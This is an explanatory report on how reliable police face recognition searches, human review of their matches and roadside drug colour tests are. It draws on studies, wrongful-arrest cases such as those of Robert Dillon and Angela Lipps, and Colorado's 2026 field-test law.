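Averaging several people's ratings improved face matching more than selecting better people did. When Balsdon and colleagues averaged the ratings of three ordinary students, the score for how well ratings separate matches from non-matches rose from 87% to 94%. For three students who had done well on the selection tests, it was 96%. Adding people beyond about eight brought almost no further improvement.

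White, Phillips and colleagues found the same with their hard pairs. One examiner was about as accurate as two of the managers or four students whose judgments were averaged. In all three groups, the averaged judgments of eight people were nearly perfect.

These gains came from averaging ratings that people gave without seeing each other's, so one person's mistakes tended to cancel another's. In police procedures, a colleague often reviews a candidate already knowing that the first operator picked them, and may repeat that operator's mistake.

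In UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018), David White describes a 2018 experiment in which one examiner's answers combined with those of the best algorithm gave a perfect score. The examiner and the software judged every pair of faces separately, and the researchers merged the results. Police operators instead judge only the faces that the software has already chosen as the most similar, so the software's choices are part of what makes their task difficult.

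### Better software, harder look-alikes

Clothier and colleagues (2024) compared how well people reviewed candidate lists from older and newer algorithms. According to Argueta and colleagues' summary, people did worse with the newer, more accurate software. They found the right face less often when it was on the list and rejected the whole list less often when it was not.

The wrong faces on a candidate list are harder to rule out when the algorithm is strong. A weak algorithm lists some people by mistake because of lighting or pose, and an operator can dismiss many of them at a glance. A strong algorithm is more likely to list the culprit, but the other people it lists also look more like the culprit. If the culprit is not in the database, the list contains only these look-alikes.

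Larger databases have the same effect, and the passport tests showed signs of this. White and colleagues had expected people to do worse on faces of another ethnicity, yet accuracy was slightly higher for non-Caucasian applicants (52.3%) than for Caucasian ones (48.1%). About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, and the researchers suggested that the software may have found closer look-alikes for them because it had more faces to choose from. The software also predated the deep neural networks now used for face search, so people may find today's lists harder than the ones on which they scored below 50%.

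### Can untrained people catch the software's mistakes?

In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues measured how often people catch an algorithm's false matches. They ran four commercial algorithms on photographs of 2,087 people, making about nine million comparisons, and removed twins. For each algorithm, they found the score thresholds at which one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million comparisons between different people would count as a match. These thresholds divided the false matches into three bands, and they took the three highest-scoring pairs from each band.

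The 801 volunteers had no training in comparing faces. Each saw 12 pairs from one algorithm, nine of different people and three of the same person, and answered on a seven-point scale. They had no time limit, and the researchers didn't tell them what the algorithm had decided. The table shows how often volunteers accepted a false match as the same person. The values for the middle band and for the separate algorithms are derived from statistics that Edakoth and colleagues published.

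| Algorithm | Loosest band (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000) | Middle band (1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000) | Strictest band (1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million) | d′ in the strictest band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 8.5% | 10% | 21% | 1.24 |
| A | 6% | 10% | 16% | 1.31 |
| B | 7% | 11% | 24% | 1.19 |
| C | 11% | 11% | 29% | 1.06 |
| D | 10% | 10% | 17% | 1.44 |

The last column shows d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which measures how well people tell true matches from false ones. It combines the share of true matches they accept with the share of false matches they accept. Neither share measures skill alone, because a person who answers "same" to every pair accepts all the true matches and all the false ones. Each share is converted to a position on a bell curve, and d′ is the distance between the two positions. At 0, people can't tell the two kinds of pair apart. Across the four algorithms, d′ fell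 from 1.81 in the loosest band to 1.24 in the strictest. For a reviewer who had no leaning towards either answer and saw equal numbers of both kinds of pair, that would be a drop from about 82% correct to about 73%.

The share of false matches that reviewers let through more than doubled, from 8.5% to 21%. Edakoth and colleagues write in one sentence that detection fell by more than half, but in their own results it fell from 91.5% to 79%.

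The volunteers also rejected a third of the true matches, if "not sure" counts as a rejection. Reviewers who remove false matches at that rate of error will also discard some correct leads. However, the mix of nine different pairs to three matching ones may have made people more likely to answer "different".

The four algorithms were about equally accurate, each missing no more than 1% of true matches at every threshold. Yet in the strictest band people accepted false matches from algorithm C nearly twice as often as those from A or D. The difference was statistically significant, so an ordinary benchmark can miss a difference that matters to a buyer. But each percentage for a single algorithm rests on only three pairs of faces, and three different pairs might have changed the order. The study is good evidence that algorithms differ in how often people accept their false matches, but weak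 evidence of which algorithms are better.

The study's pictures were far cleaner than those in casework, with every face turned to the camera under even light, and its volunteers judged single pairs instead of choosing from a list. The researchers expect the decline in accuracy to extend to lists. They also expect people to do even worse with look-alikes beyond the one-in-a-million threshold, which they couldn't test. But they deliberately picked the hardest pairs in each band, so reviewers would probably catch more of the look-alikes in an average batch.

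Police should not loosen the threshold to make the operator's job easier. Suppose the software makes a million comparisons between different people. At the one-in-1,000 threshold, it produces about 1,000 false matches, and at the volunteers' error rates the operator would accept roughly 90 of them. At one in 100,000, it produces about ten, and the operator would accept two or three. The operator catches a smaller share of false matches at the stricter threshold, but far fewer innocent people come under suspicion.

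An operator who asks for a fixed number of faces loses that protection. In a search of 19 million photographs for someone who isn't among them, about 19 strangers would score above even the one-in-a-million threshold. All the faces on a list of ten could therefore be closer look-alikes than any the volunteers saw.

### Whether human review works

Edakoth and colleagues interpret their results as support for human review, even by non-experts. Untrained people caught about four in five of the hardest false matches, and trained examiners would probably catch more. People can also use scars, tattoos and other details that an algorithm may ignore. On this view, forces should concentrate on choosing software whose mistakes people can see.

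Some researchers doubt that people help much when they work with the software. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, showed people the decisions of a simulated face recognition system while they compared faces. The participants became more accurate, but never as accurate as the system alone. They overruled many of its correct decisions and often failed to correct its errors, even when the system was wrong only about pairs that at least 89% of people get right. How the screen shows the system's decision probably affects how well people use it.

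Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, suggested why human review can look better in experiments than it is in police work. Software often misses a true match because of a face mask, an injury or a bad photograph, and a person can see the cause and allow for it. A false match by a good algorithm usually involves two people who also look alike to humans. In tests that mix both kinds of error, people can therefore seem generally able to correct the software when they mainly correct its misses, rather than the false matches that can put an innocent person in custody.

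The evidence favours human review as a second filter when the photographs are clear, the software's match threshold is strict, and the reviewer judges each pair without knowing the software's answer. It doesn't support relying on a non-specialist to match a blurred still to a face from a long list of look-alikes. In the closest tests of that task, untrained people were wrong about half the time, even though the pictures were much better. Experience and short courses did not improve the result, so a force that wants reliable operators has to find them by testing and ask more than one of them to judge each match.

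Forces also need to test the software and its operators together. White and colleagues suggested inserting known matches into the lists that staff review at work, and a force could add lists that it knows contain no match. It should repeat the test whenever it changes its algorithm. The Home Office's replacement for the software on the Police National Database may well find more culprits and treat groups more evenly, but if Clothier and colleagues are right, the officers who review its lists will have a harder job than they do now.

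## Acting on a match

An investigator who gets a name from a face search needs evidence that can distinguish the culprit from a look-alike, and comparing the two pictures again adds little.

### What to check before an arrest

Evidence is independent of the match if an innocent look-alike would be no more likely than anyone else to fit it. Fingerprints from the scene and phone records that place the candidate nearby are independent in this sense. A witness's choice of the candidate's photograph is not, and neither is a colleague's opinion that the two pictures look alike.

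Everyone in a database of custody photographs has been in custody, so a previous arrest adds little support to a match from that database. Living near the scene is consistent with a candidate being the offender but does not point to them in particular, whereas a solid alibi rules them out. Investigators should therefore start with the checks that can exclude the candidate, many of which take only a phone call or a second look at the footage.

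The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) keeps a list of people whom US police wrongly arrested after a face search. In an ACLU article, Yu and Wessler describe what officers overlooked in several of these cases.

| Check | Where to look | What police overlooked |
|---|---|---|
| Build and distinguishing marks | Footage, witness descriptions, a recent photograph | Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. Michael Oliver had full sleeves of tattoos. |
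| Whereabouts at the time | Phone, bank, work and travel records, social media | Kimberlee Williams's posts placed her in Oklahoma when someone was defrauding banks in Maryland. |
| Traces from the scene | DNA, fingerprints | Police arrested Nijeer Parks before they had test results that would have pointed to someone else. |
| Other leads in the file | Names, accounts, payments | In the Maryland fraud, nobody looked into the name on a fraudulent cheque. |

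The investigator should ask the search unit which picture it used, how good that picture was, how many candidates came back and how the others scored. Any warrant application should include those answers and anything that counts against the match.

### Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a theft from a shop and held him for about thirty hours. The arrest followed the Michigan search described earlier, which used poor stills. Police had put an outdated licence photograph of him in a lineup, and a witness picked it. Neither the search nor the lineup could show where Williams had been on the day of the theft. In the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, his lawyers allege that the detective misled the judge by leaving facts out of the warrant application. They add that Detroit had no policy on face recognition at the time.

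Three years later the city's police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking. A search with video from a petrol station had returned an old booking photograph of her. Argueta and colleagues, who reproduce the lineup, report that police used an old driving licence photograph in it although a newer one existed. The victim chose that photograph. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, but the victim's description had not mentioned a pregnancy and the woman in the footage wasn't pregnant. An officer who visited Woodruff before asking for a warrant would have noticed the discrepancy, and the officers who came to arrest her could have noticed it too. She spent 11 hours in detention.

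Detroit's police chief blamed investigative lapses, not the software, according to Michigan Public's *Detroit Police Chief says faulty police work, not facial recognition, to blame* (2023). He had a point, since a basic check would have cleared Woodruff. But the software had found a woman who resembled the carjacker, which made the victim more likely to misidentify her. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that a judge called the arrest "troubling for many reasons" but dismissed Woodruff's suit because her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause.

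### Robert Dillon

Robert Dillon's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) gives the most detailed account of any of these arrests, though only from his side. Late on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. An officer used his phone to photograph the surveillance footage on a computer screen. Dillon's lawyers believe that police searched with these photographs, in which the man's face is blurred, turned away and partly in shadow.

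On 15 December a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, which had run the search, reported that Dillon, a crab fisherman in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away, was "a 93% match on facial features". As far as Dillon's lawyers know, the sergeant did not pass on the other candidates, their scores or any warning about the picture. The investigating officer did not ask for them.

That officer already had good reason to doubt the match, because the restaurant's manager had told him that the man was a regular customer, which is unlikely for someone who lives 300 miles away. The restaurant might also have had older, perhaps sharper footage of the man. He seemed to have ordered online, so it may have had his phone number or payment details too. The lawyers believe that police asked for none of this.

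The officer telephoned Dillon, who said that he had never been to the town and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. Comparing the scar with the footage would have taken minutes. The officer also asked for licence plate records, which showed that no plate reader in the county had recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the three days around the incident. That is weak evidence of innocence, because a car may not pass a reader and a person can travel without their own car. But it was the only check that did not depend on Dillon's face, and it did not support the match.

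The manager then picked Dillon's photograph from a set of six and said she was "100%" sure. She had been busy that night and had not heard all of what the man said to the girl. Police never showed the girl any photographs. After six months without activity, the officer applied for a warrant that cited the 93% and the manager's choice. He left out the plate search, the phone call, the distance and the remark about a regular customer. A judge signed the warrant the next day. Deputies arrested Dillon on 26 August 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charge 59 days later.

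Jacksonville Beach police already had a written order that search results were "strictly investigative leads" and that officers must make their own identification. The order didn't explain what counts as corroboration, so an officer could believe a lineup was enough. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs Florida's search system, told ABC News that its training requires an independent investigation and that results are "never 'matches'" (*Man sues law enforcement*, 2026).

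### Angela Lipps

Police arrested Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, after a search of the wrong picture. In spring 2025 a woman used a fake identity card in a series of frauds at banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the card's photograph through their own software, which returned a social media picture of Lipps. They shared the result with Fargo's detectives, who wrongly assumed that West Fargo police had also searched the surveillance pictures, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026).

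Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, later acknowledged that the photograph on a fake card may not show the person carrying it. Even a perfect match would therefore have established only whose face was on the card. The detectives needed to compare Lipps with the woman in the footage, who had a different build, features and tattoos, according to the lawsuit described in ABC News's *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

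West Fargo's detectives had the same lead and decided that they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone. Fargo sent its case to prosecutors. The police timeline in Coen's *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (2026) shows how long the mistake then lasted:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Fargo police send the case to prosecutors |
| 1 July | Prosecutors issue charges and a judge issues a warrant |
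| 14 July | Officers arrest Lipps in Tennessee |
| 30 October | She arrives at the jail in North Dakota |
| 5 December | Fargo police learn that she is in custody |
| 12 December | Her lawyer offers evidence in her favour |
| 23 December | Prosecutors and the detective agree that the evidence is inconclusive, and she goes free |

Lipps's bank records placed her in Tennessee during the frauds. Her lawyers have seen no sign that officers checked whether she had travelled to North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. She spent more than five months in custody, though part of the delay in Tennessee was due to alleged probation violations in an unrelated matter. She was freed 11 days after her lawyer came forward.

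Zibolski at first defended the case by saying that a prosecutor and a judge had both found probable cause. But both relied on the file the police had prepared, and a reviewer can't easily notice that a check is missing. KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026) reports that he later admitted to "steps that we overlooked". Fargo's unit commanders must now approve every search, and only state or federal bodies may run one. Prosecutors have dropped the charges, but one of Lipps's lawyers told Ratanpal in September 2026 that nobody had formally cleared her (*Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*, 2026).

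### Alvi Choudhury

In England, a search of the Police National Database matched Alvi Choudhury to a still of a burglar in Milton Keynes, and Hampshire Police arrested him at the request of Thames Valley Police. His solicitor, Iain Gould, describes the arrest in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*. Choudhury lived in Southampton, over 100 miles away, and had no convictions. The database held his photograph only because police had wrongly arrested him once before, and the photograph was more than four years old when the burglary happened.

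The officers who came to interview Choudhury quickly agreed that he was not the man in the picture, but by then he had spent almost ten hours in custody. The arresting officers could probably have settled the question at his door by comparing him with the still. Distance from the crime and a clean record don't rule anyone out, since burglars travel and some have never been caught, but together they were reason enough to ask him, before detaining him, where he had been.

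Gould also points out that Choudhury belongs to groups for which the software makes more false matches. The National Physical Laboratory's test found a higher false match rate for Asian men than for white men, and a rate of 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29, against 0.1% for those aged 41 to 76. Choudhury's match got past both rounds of human review. After the laboratory's report, the police and crime commissioners, who oversee forces in England and Wales, had said that individuals had avoided known harm "more by luck than design".

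### Why a lineup repeats the match

In a photo lineup, a witness looks at the suspect's picture among pictures of people known to be innocent, called fillers. Officers usually choose fillers who resemble the suspect. This makes the test unfair when the suspect comes from a face search, as Dillon's lawyers argue. The software selected the suspect for resembling the culprit, while officers chose the fillers for resembling the suspect, so an innocent suspect is likely to be the closest match to the face the witness remembers. A witness who picks that suspect repeats the software's mistake for the same reason. In more than half of the US cases the lawyers count, police showed such a lineup to a witness who picked the wrong person.

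Argueta and colleagues tested the effect with 104 students. Each student studied a photograph of a "culprit" and then spent up to five minutes sorting eight pictures by whether they showed him. After a short break, the student looked at a lineup of six booking photographs, one at a time, and decided whether each showed the same man. Some lineups included the culprit. In the others, the researchers replaced him with the most similar face a recognition program found in a database of 500, 5,000 or 24,000 images. The other five photographs, the fillers, stayed the same for each culprit.

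| Lineup | Number | Chose the culprit | Chose the look-alike | Chose a filler | Chose nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culprit present | 102 | 54.9% | – | 14.7% | 30.4% |
| Look-alike from 500 images | 208 | – | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| Look-alike from 5,000 images | 208 | – | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| Look-alike from 24,000 images | 104 | – | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

The students chose the look-alike more than twice as often when he came from the largest database. They may have done so because he looked more like the culprit. The program's average similarity score for the culprit and the look-alike rose from 0.18 to 0.25 to 0.41 as the database grew, while its score for the look-alike and the fillers barely changed.

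Argueta and colleagues also conclude that larger databases made witnesses more confident in their mistakes, but the evidence for this is weaker. On a scale of 1 to 10, students who picked someone gave an average confidence of 5.8 with the 500-image database, 5.4 with 5,000 images and 6.2 with 24,000. Only the difference between the 5,000-image and 24,000-image databases was statistically significant. The averages also include students who picked a filler, so they don't measure confidence in the look-alike alone.

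The study is small. The 20.2% is 21 choices, and the experiment used eight culprits, all African-American men. The students had studied clear photographs minutes earlier, while Dillon's witness looked at her lineup more than two months after the incident. However, police databases can be thousands of times larger than 24,000 images and may contain closer look-alikes. An operator normally chooses the candidate in police work, but Argueta and colleagues doubt that this would remove the effect.

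These results allow a rough estimate of how much a lineup adds. In the earlier invented example, 35% of Operator A's picks were right. If the lineup rates from the experiment applied, a witness's choice of A's candidate would raise the chance that he was the culprit to 78% with look-alikes from the 500-image database. With look-alikes from the 24,000-image database, the chance would rise only to 59%, so about two in five of the people the witness chose would still be innocent.

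Choosing fillers who look more like the culprit may not solve the problem. Argueta and colleagues describe earlier work by Bergold and Heaton, which found that witnesses pick innocent fillers more often when the fillers are very similar. A simpler improvement is to use the most recent photograph of the suspect, which the Detroit police did not do in either case.

Under an Indiana law that took effect in 2026, police who used face recognition to identify a suspect "may not conduct a lineup unless there is other evidence" that the person committed the crime. The law follows the American Psychological Association's advice that police should have evidence against a person before putting them in any lineup. Detroit's rule applies at a later stage, and officers there may no longer request a warrant based only on a face search and a lineup.

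Indiana's order of steps is better, because a witness who has already picked the wrong face may later remember that face as the culprit's. The rule would probably have stopped Dillon's lineup, since the officer had no other evidence against him. But a rule about lineups cannot prevent an arrest made without one. The Maryland detectives who pursued Kimberlee Williams only looked at the two pictures and thought they were similar.

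### Counting the wrongful arrests

Published counts of wrongful arrests in the US differ because their compilers knew of different cases. In March 2026 the Federation of American Scientists put the number at "at least nine". In April, Yu and Wessler named fourteen people. In June, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put it at "over a dozen", which is consistent with the ACLU's list. Dillon's lawyers counted fifteen in July. By then, reporters had uncovered the case of Jalil Richardson, a North Carolina man who spent nearly three months in jail after a search in Jacksonville.

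All fourteen arrests had happened by August 2025, so the rise from nine to fourteen does not mean that police made five more wrongful arrests that spring. Even fifteen is a minimum, because neither the ACLU's list nor Dillon's complaint includes Alain Vizcay Osorio. Police arrested him in 2024, and in November 2026 a Kentucky judge allowed his lawsuit to proceed, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

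Cases can take years to become public, and defendants cannot challenge a search that nobody has disclosed. Police arrested Christopher Gatlin in August 2021, and his case became public in January 2025. Kimberlee Williams's arrest in June 2021 became public only in April 2026. In her case, a bank investigator sent the suspect's picture to an email list of police and private investigators, and somebody on the list ran a search and replied with her name. The investigator told police in one county that the name came from face recognition software, but told police in two others only that someone had "recognized" her.

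The known cases are also the ones in which innocence was easiest to prove. Kimberlee Williams, Dillon, Lipps and Randal Quran Reid, whom police arrested in Georgia on a Louisiana warrant, all lived far from the crimes. A look-alike who lives a mile from the scene and spent the evening alone has a much weaker defence and may never appear on a list of wrongful arrests. The ACLU's list does not include Willie Allen Lynch, whom Jacksonville police arrested in 2015 over a $50 drug sale. He has always maintained that the search picked the wrong man, but he could not get enough information about it before trial to test the match.

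Calculating a rate per search would also require the number of searches, which is not counted nationally in the US. Even the number of agencies using a single system is uncertain. For Florida's system in 2022, Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* gives 263 police departments, while Dillon's lawyers give at least 196 agencies. The NYPD made 2,878 arrests from face searches in its first five years of using them, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The known errors are few by comparison, but nobody has published how many of the people arrested were guilty. The known cases can therefore show how wrongful arrests happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

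### Matches acted on within minutes

Dillon's match was more than eight months old when deputies arrested him, so there was plenty of time to check it. Officers using live face recognition have only minutes. The software compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watch list of wanted people, and alerts nearby officers when a score passes the threshold. Police and US immigration agents can also photograph someone with a phone and search for the face on the spot.

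London's Metropolitan Police credits fixed street cameras with 100 arrests, including that of a kidnapping suspect, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The benefit is clear when an alert finds someone officers have long been looking for. But the arrest count leaves out people whom officers stopped by mistake, and a force would also have to count them to judge the method.

Live use needs a far stricter threshold than a search for one culprit, because the software compares every passer-by with everyone on the list. Suppose 50,000 people walk past a camera linked to a watch list of 10,000, and 50 of them are on the list. The software makes 500 million comparisons. If one in a million comparisons between different people produces a false match, officers get about 500 false alerts. Even if the software recognises all 50 people on the list, only 9% of the alerts are right. If a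 stricter threshold cuts the false match rate to one in 100 million, officers get about five false alerts and 91% of the alerts are right, provided the software still recognises all 50.

Untrained staff at the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid acted on such alerts between 2012 and 2020. When the company's software flagged customers as known shoplifters, employees confronted them, sometimes made them leave, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. The Federation of American Scientists attributes the errors partly to poor photographs and poor training. Federal regulators later barred the company from using face recognition in its shops for five years, noting that stores in mainly Black and Asian communities had more false positives.

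Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that detains and deports people, uses face recognition to identify people and determine their immigration status. The Federation of American Scientists warns that a wrong match could lead agents to detain or deport an American citizen. Even a correct match can only lead agents to a record, which may be out of date, and the lack of a match doesn't show whether someone is a citizen.

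Unlike a detective working from a still, officers on the street have the person in front of them, so they can compare the watch-list photograph with the person's face, look for scars and tattoos, and ask for a name and documents. If the answers conflict with the alert, they should let the person go unless they have some other reason for the stop. If the answers fit and the wanted person's prints are on file, a fingerprint check can confirm the identity before the officers rely on it. They also need to confirm that the warrant or other ground for arrest is still in force, because a correct match doesn't show that.

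## Testing drugs and DNA in the field

An officer who doubts a face match can look at the person again, but can't identify a white powder by sight. The officer needs a chemical test or an instrument, and has to trust the colour or drug name it shows. Police also run machines that produce a DNA profile from a swab in under two hours, and the operators have to trust those results too.

### How a colour test works

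Colour tests use a reagent, a chemical that changes colour when it reacts with particular groups of atoms. The most common cocaine test uses cobalt thiocyanate, a pink liquid that turns blue when it touches cocaine. ProPublica's *Busted* reports that more than 80 other compounds also turn it blue, including methadone, some acne medicines and several household cleaners. The working group that recommends methods for US drug laboratories places colour tests in the least selective of its three categories, alongside measuring a melting point.

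Officers are likely to encounter some of these compounds, because dealers often dilute cocaine with levamisole or lidocaine, and both can turn the liquid blue. Kranenburg, Verduin and colleagues (2020) report in *Rapid and robust on‐scene detection of cocaine in street samples* that more than 40% of seized cocaine contains levamisole. Officers may therefore find a bag of pure levamisole among a dealer's belongings, where a positive result would probably go unquestioned.

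Methamphetamine kits have similar problems. One type uses the Marquis reagent, a mix of sulphuric acid and formaldehyde that changes colour with more than 100 compounds. Methamphetamine should turn it orange and then brown, but sugar can do the same. In September 2023 the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, which two months later supplied the "93% match" in Robert Dillon's case, told its officers to stop using one company's cocaine kit. A detective had found that common medicines such as Benadryl tested positive.

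Officers can also make errors when using the kits. Some kits contain three tubes that officers must break in a set order, and the wrong order can invalidate the result. Cold slows the colour change, while heat speeds it up or stops it. Flashing police lights and sun glare make similar shades hard to tell apart. In South Carolina, a deputy tested white streaks from the bonnet of a college footballer's car and told his partner, "it turned pink man, that's cocaine ain't it?" Cobalt thiocyanate stays pink when there is no cocaine, so if he was using that test, he read a negative result as a positive one. The player, Shai Werts, had told the deputies that the streaks were bird droppings, and a laboratory found no illegal drug in them.

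### The Hillsborough County experiment

In the first seven months of 2014, deputies in Hillsborough County, Florida, arrested 15 people on drug charges for substances that the state laboratory found were not the suspected drugs. Christopher Baumann, a lieutenant who had worked in narcotics, decided to test the methamphetamine kits himself, according to ProPublica's *Confusion Over Drug Tests Highlights Lack of Training For Officers*.

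Baumann put material labelled methamphetamine into a pouch. The liquid turned purplish, which he took for a positive result. He then broke the ampoules in an empty pouch and got the same colour. He concluded that the kits were giving false positives and told his superiors, who recalled them. Prosecutors dropped charges against a number of people.

Baumann had misread the kits' colours, and the office's records showed that the deputies had too, partly because the directions on the pouches were ambiguous. The kits were not at fault. The office had to go back to the prosecutors, who might already have dropped some sound cases.

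His experiment was a good one, since a chemist would also run a known sample and a blank. The blank showed him what a negative result looks like, and he only needed to show the pouches to someone who knew the right colours. It is less clear why a sample labelled as methamphetamine gave the same colour as an empty pouch. The sample may have been mislabelled, since other records suggest that the office trained its drug dogs on material that was not drugs.

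Instead of introducing training, the sheriff's office switched to another kit from the same manufacturer, Sirchie, which contained the Marquis reagent. The office's training division had no material on the kits. The new kit's colours may have been easier to read, but substances such as sugar could still produce the colour that indicates a drug.

In January 2015 Hillsborough deputies stopped Gil Ramirez Martinez, who raised chickens, and found syringes of clear liquid in his car. Under national guidance, police should not field-test liquids, though leading manufacturers explain how to do it. The deputies' kit indicated methamphetamine, and Martinez spent seven hours in jail. A month later the state laboratory found that the liquid was not methamphetamine. His lawyer said it was medicine for his chickens.

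Other forces take more care. In Phoenix, only specialist officers may use the kits, and they must first take a two-day class and score 100% on a practical exam. Every year they retrain for four hours and retake the exam. Las Vegas officers must repeat their course if the laboratory contradicts two of their positive results within 12 months. This rule depends on laboratories telling officers about false positives, which they rarely do.

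Even in Las Vegas, officers misread test colours and contaminated samples. In 2014 the city's crime laboratory argued that police should stop using the tests as grounds for arrest for certain drugs, including methamphetamine. Training can reduce reading errors, but it does not change the tests' chemistry.

### Where the figure of 30,000 comes from

The estimate that about 773,000 US drug arrests a year involve a colour test comes from a survey by the Quattrone Center at the University of Pennsylvania. Miller and colleagues contacted police in the ten largest towns and cities of each state, and 82 agencies in 38 states gave usable estimates of the share of their drug arrests in which officers used a field test. The researchers excluded agencies that had more selective instruments. The average share across the remaining 69 was 49.9%, counting agencies that used no tests as zero.

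They then estimated from FBI records for 2010 to 2019 that police make 1.55 million drug arrests in a typical year. Half of that is about 773,000. They multiplied this number by 3.7%, the average share of suspected drugs sent to laboratories that turned out to contain no controlled substance, to get 28,800 people a year, which the report rounds to 30,000.

The 3.7% figure is the weakest part of the calculation. It is the average of seven sets of laboratory records, covering more than 190,000 submissions, in which the share ranges from 1.3% in Wyoming to 6.6% in Virginia. Applying those two shares to all 773,000 arrests would give about 10,000 and 51,000 people. The records also include substances that no officer had field-tested. If a positive test makes it more likely that a substance is a drug, 3.7% is too high for the substances that tested positive. But many cases that end in a quick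 guilty plea never reach a laboratory, and the share could be higher among those. Miller and colleagues warn against treating 3.7% as the error rate of the kits.

The figure of 773,000 should also be read with caution. Most agencies reported using the tests either in fewer than 10% of drug arrests or in more than 90%, so the average describes few of them. Only 15 of the 63 agencies that use the tests said that officers usually test before an arrest. Another 38 said that officers usually test after the arrest but before charging, and ten said after charging. Although the report's summary says that all 773,000 people "will be arrested based on field drug tests", for many of them the test could not have caused the arrest, though it may have helped to sustain the charge.

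### What the higher error rates measure

Articles about field tests often quote much higher rates, from 15% to 38%. These come from particular places and count different things.

| Where | Quoted rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Seven sets of US laboratory records | 3.7% | Suspected drugs sent to a laboratory, whether or not police had field-tested them, that contained no controlled substance |
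| Savannah police, 2018 | 15.4% | Positive field tests that the laboratory did not confirm (6 of 39) |
| Florida laboratories, 2015 | 21% | Items suspected to be methamphetamine that were something else, in about half of cases another illegal drug |
| Massachusetts prisons, over 21 months | 32% | Positive tests for synthetic cannabinoids that the laboratory did not confirm (55 items) |
| Massachusetts prisons, one year | 38% | The prison department's own figure for the same kind of test |
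| Las Vegas police, four years | 71% | Errors on cocaine tests that were false positives and not false negatives |

The Savannah and Massachusetts figures show how often a positive result was wrong, not how often a kit wrongly reports a legal substance as a drug. They depend partly on how many harmless items staff test, just as the share of correct face matches depends on how often the culprit is on file. Nobody recorded how Savannah chose its cases, so police may have picked the doubtful ones. The Las Vegas figure divides the test's failures into two kinds but doesn't measure how often the test fails.

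A Colorado working group reported in December 2025 that about 33% of the state prisons' field tests were false positives, close to the Massachusetts rate, according to the Reason Foundation's *Colorado becomes the first state to address wrongful arrests and convictions*. Prison staff there routinely used unconfirmed results to move prisoners to higher-security housing or take away credits towards earlier release. Only four of the state's 23 district attorneys replied to the group's survey about their use of the tests, and all four said they send a substance to a laboratory only when the case goes to trial.

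### Guilty pleas before the laboratory test

Very few drug cases reach trial. In a survey of only 18 prosecutors' offices, 16 (89%) said they accept guilty pleas without laboratory confirmation. This result is consistent with a larger federal survey of 146 laboratories, in which 67% said plea agreements were one reason police did not send them samples, and 46% said they do not test a sample they already have once the defendant has pleaded guilty.

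Houston is an exception, because its laboratory kept testing samples after the cases had closed. In Harris County, which includes most of the city, the results exposed 212 people whose supposed drugs contained no controlled substance. All of them had pleaded guilty, on average four days after arrest, compared with 22 days for people who did have drugs. Miller and colleagues don't explain the gap, but detention puts pressure to plead guilty on anyone who can't afford bail. In Oklahoma, Cody Gregg was in jail on $50,000 bail when he pleaded guilty to trafficking cocaine and received a 15-year sentence. The laboratory later found no drug in the bag, which Gregg said held powdered milk from a food pantry.

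Miller and colleagues propose making every such plea conditional on a laboratory test. The defendant could plead guilty at once and go home, with the right to withdraw the plea if the laboratory found no controlled substance. This would keep cases moving, but laboratories would have to test many more samples.

### Colorado's law

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1020* (2026) is a milder remedy. The governor signed it on 26 March 2026, and it applies to offences from that date. Its two main rules apply only when someone has used a colour test.

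- An officer may not arrest a person when the sole basis is a level 1 drug misdemeanour for possession, an offence below a felony, or a municipal possession charge. The officer must issue a summons to appear in court.
- Before accepting a plea to any drug possession charge, including a felony, the judge must warn the defendant that the tests can give false positives and are inadmissible in court. The judge must also explain that the defendant may plead not guilty and request a test by an accredited laboratory.

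The judge must also say that the tests have "known error rates". This is misleading, because Miller and colleagues found that nobody knows the true rate.

The law has had wide support. The Colorado Senate Committee on Judiciary's *Bill Summary For HB26-1020* (2026) records that the state's District Attorneys' Council testified in favour, and no legislator voted against it. This may be partly because the law changes little. It does not ban the kits or require a laboratory test, and officers can still arrest people for felony possession after a positive result.

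It also leaves a gap, because the ban on arrest applies only if an officer used a colour test. An officer who relies on a scanner, or on judgement alone, can still make an arrest. Miller and colleagues had warned that replacing the kits with officers' own judgement could increase errors. This will be difficult to check because the law does not require police to record which test they used. The state's public safety department estimated that tracking this would cost $8,800, but Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1020* (2026) left that sum out of the bill's costs because the bill did not call for tracking.

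### Scanners that compare a spectrum with a library

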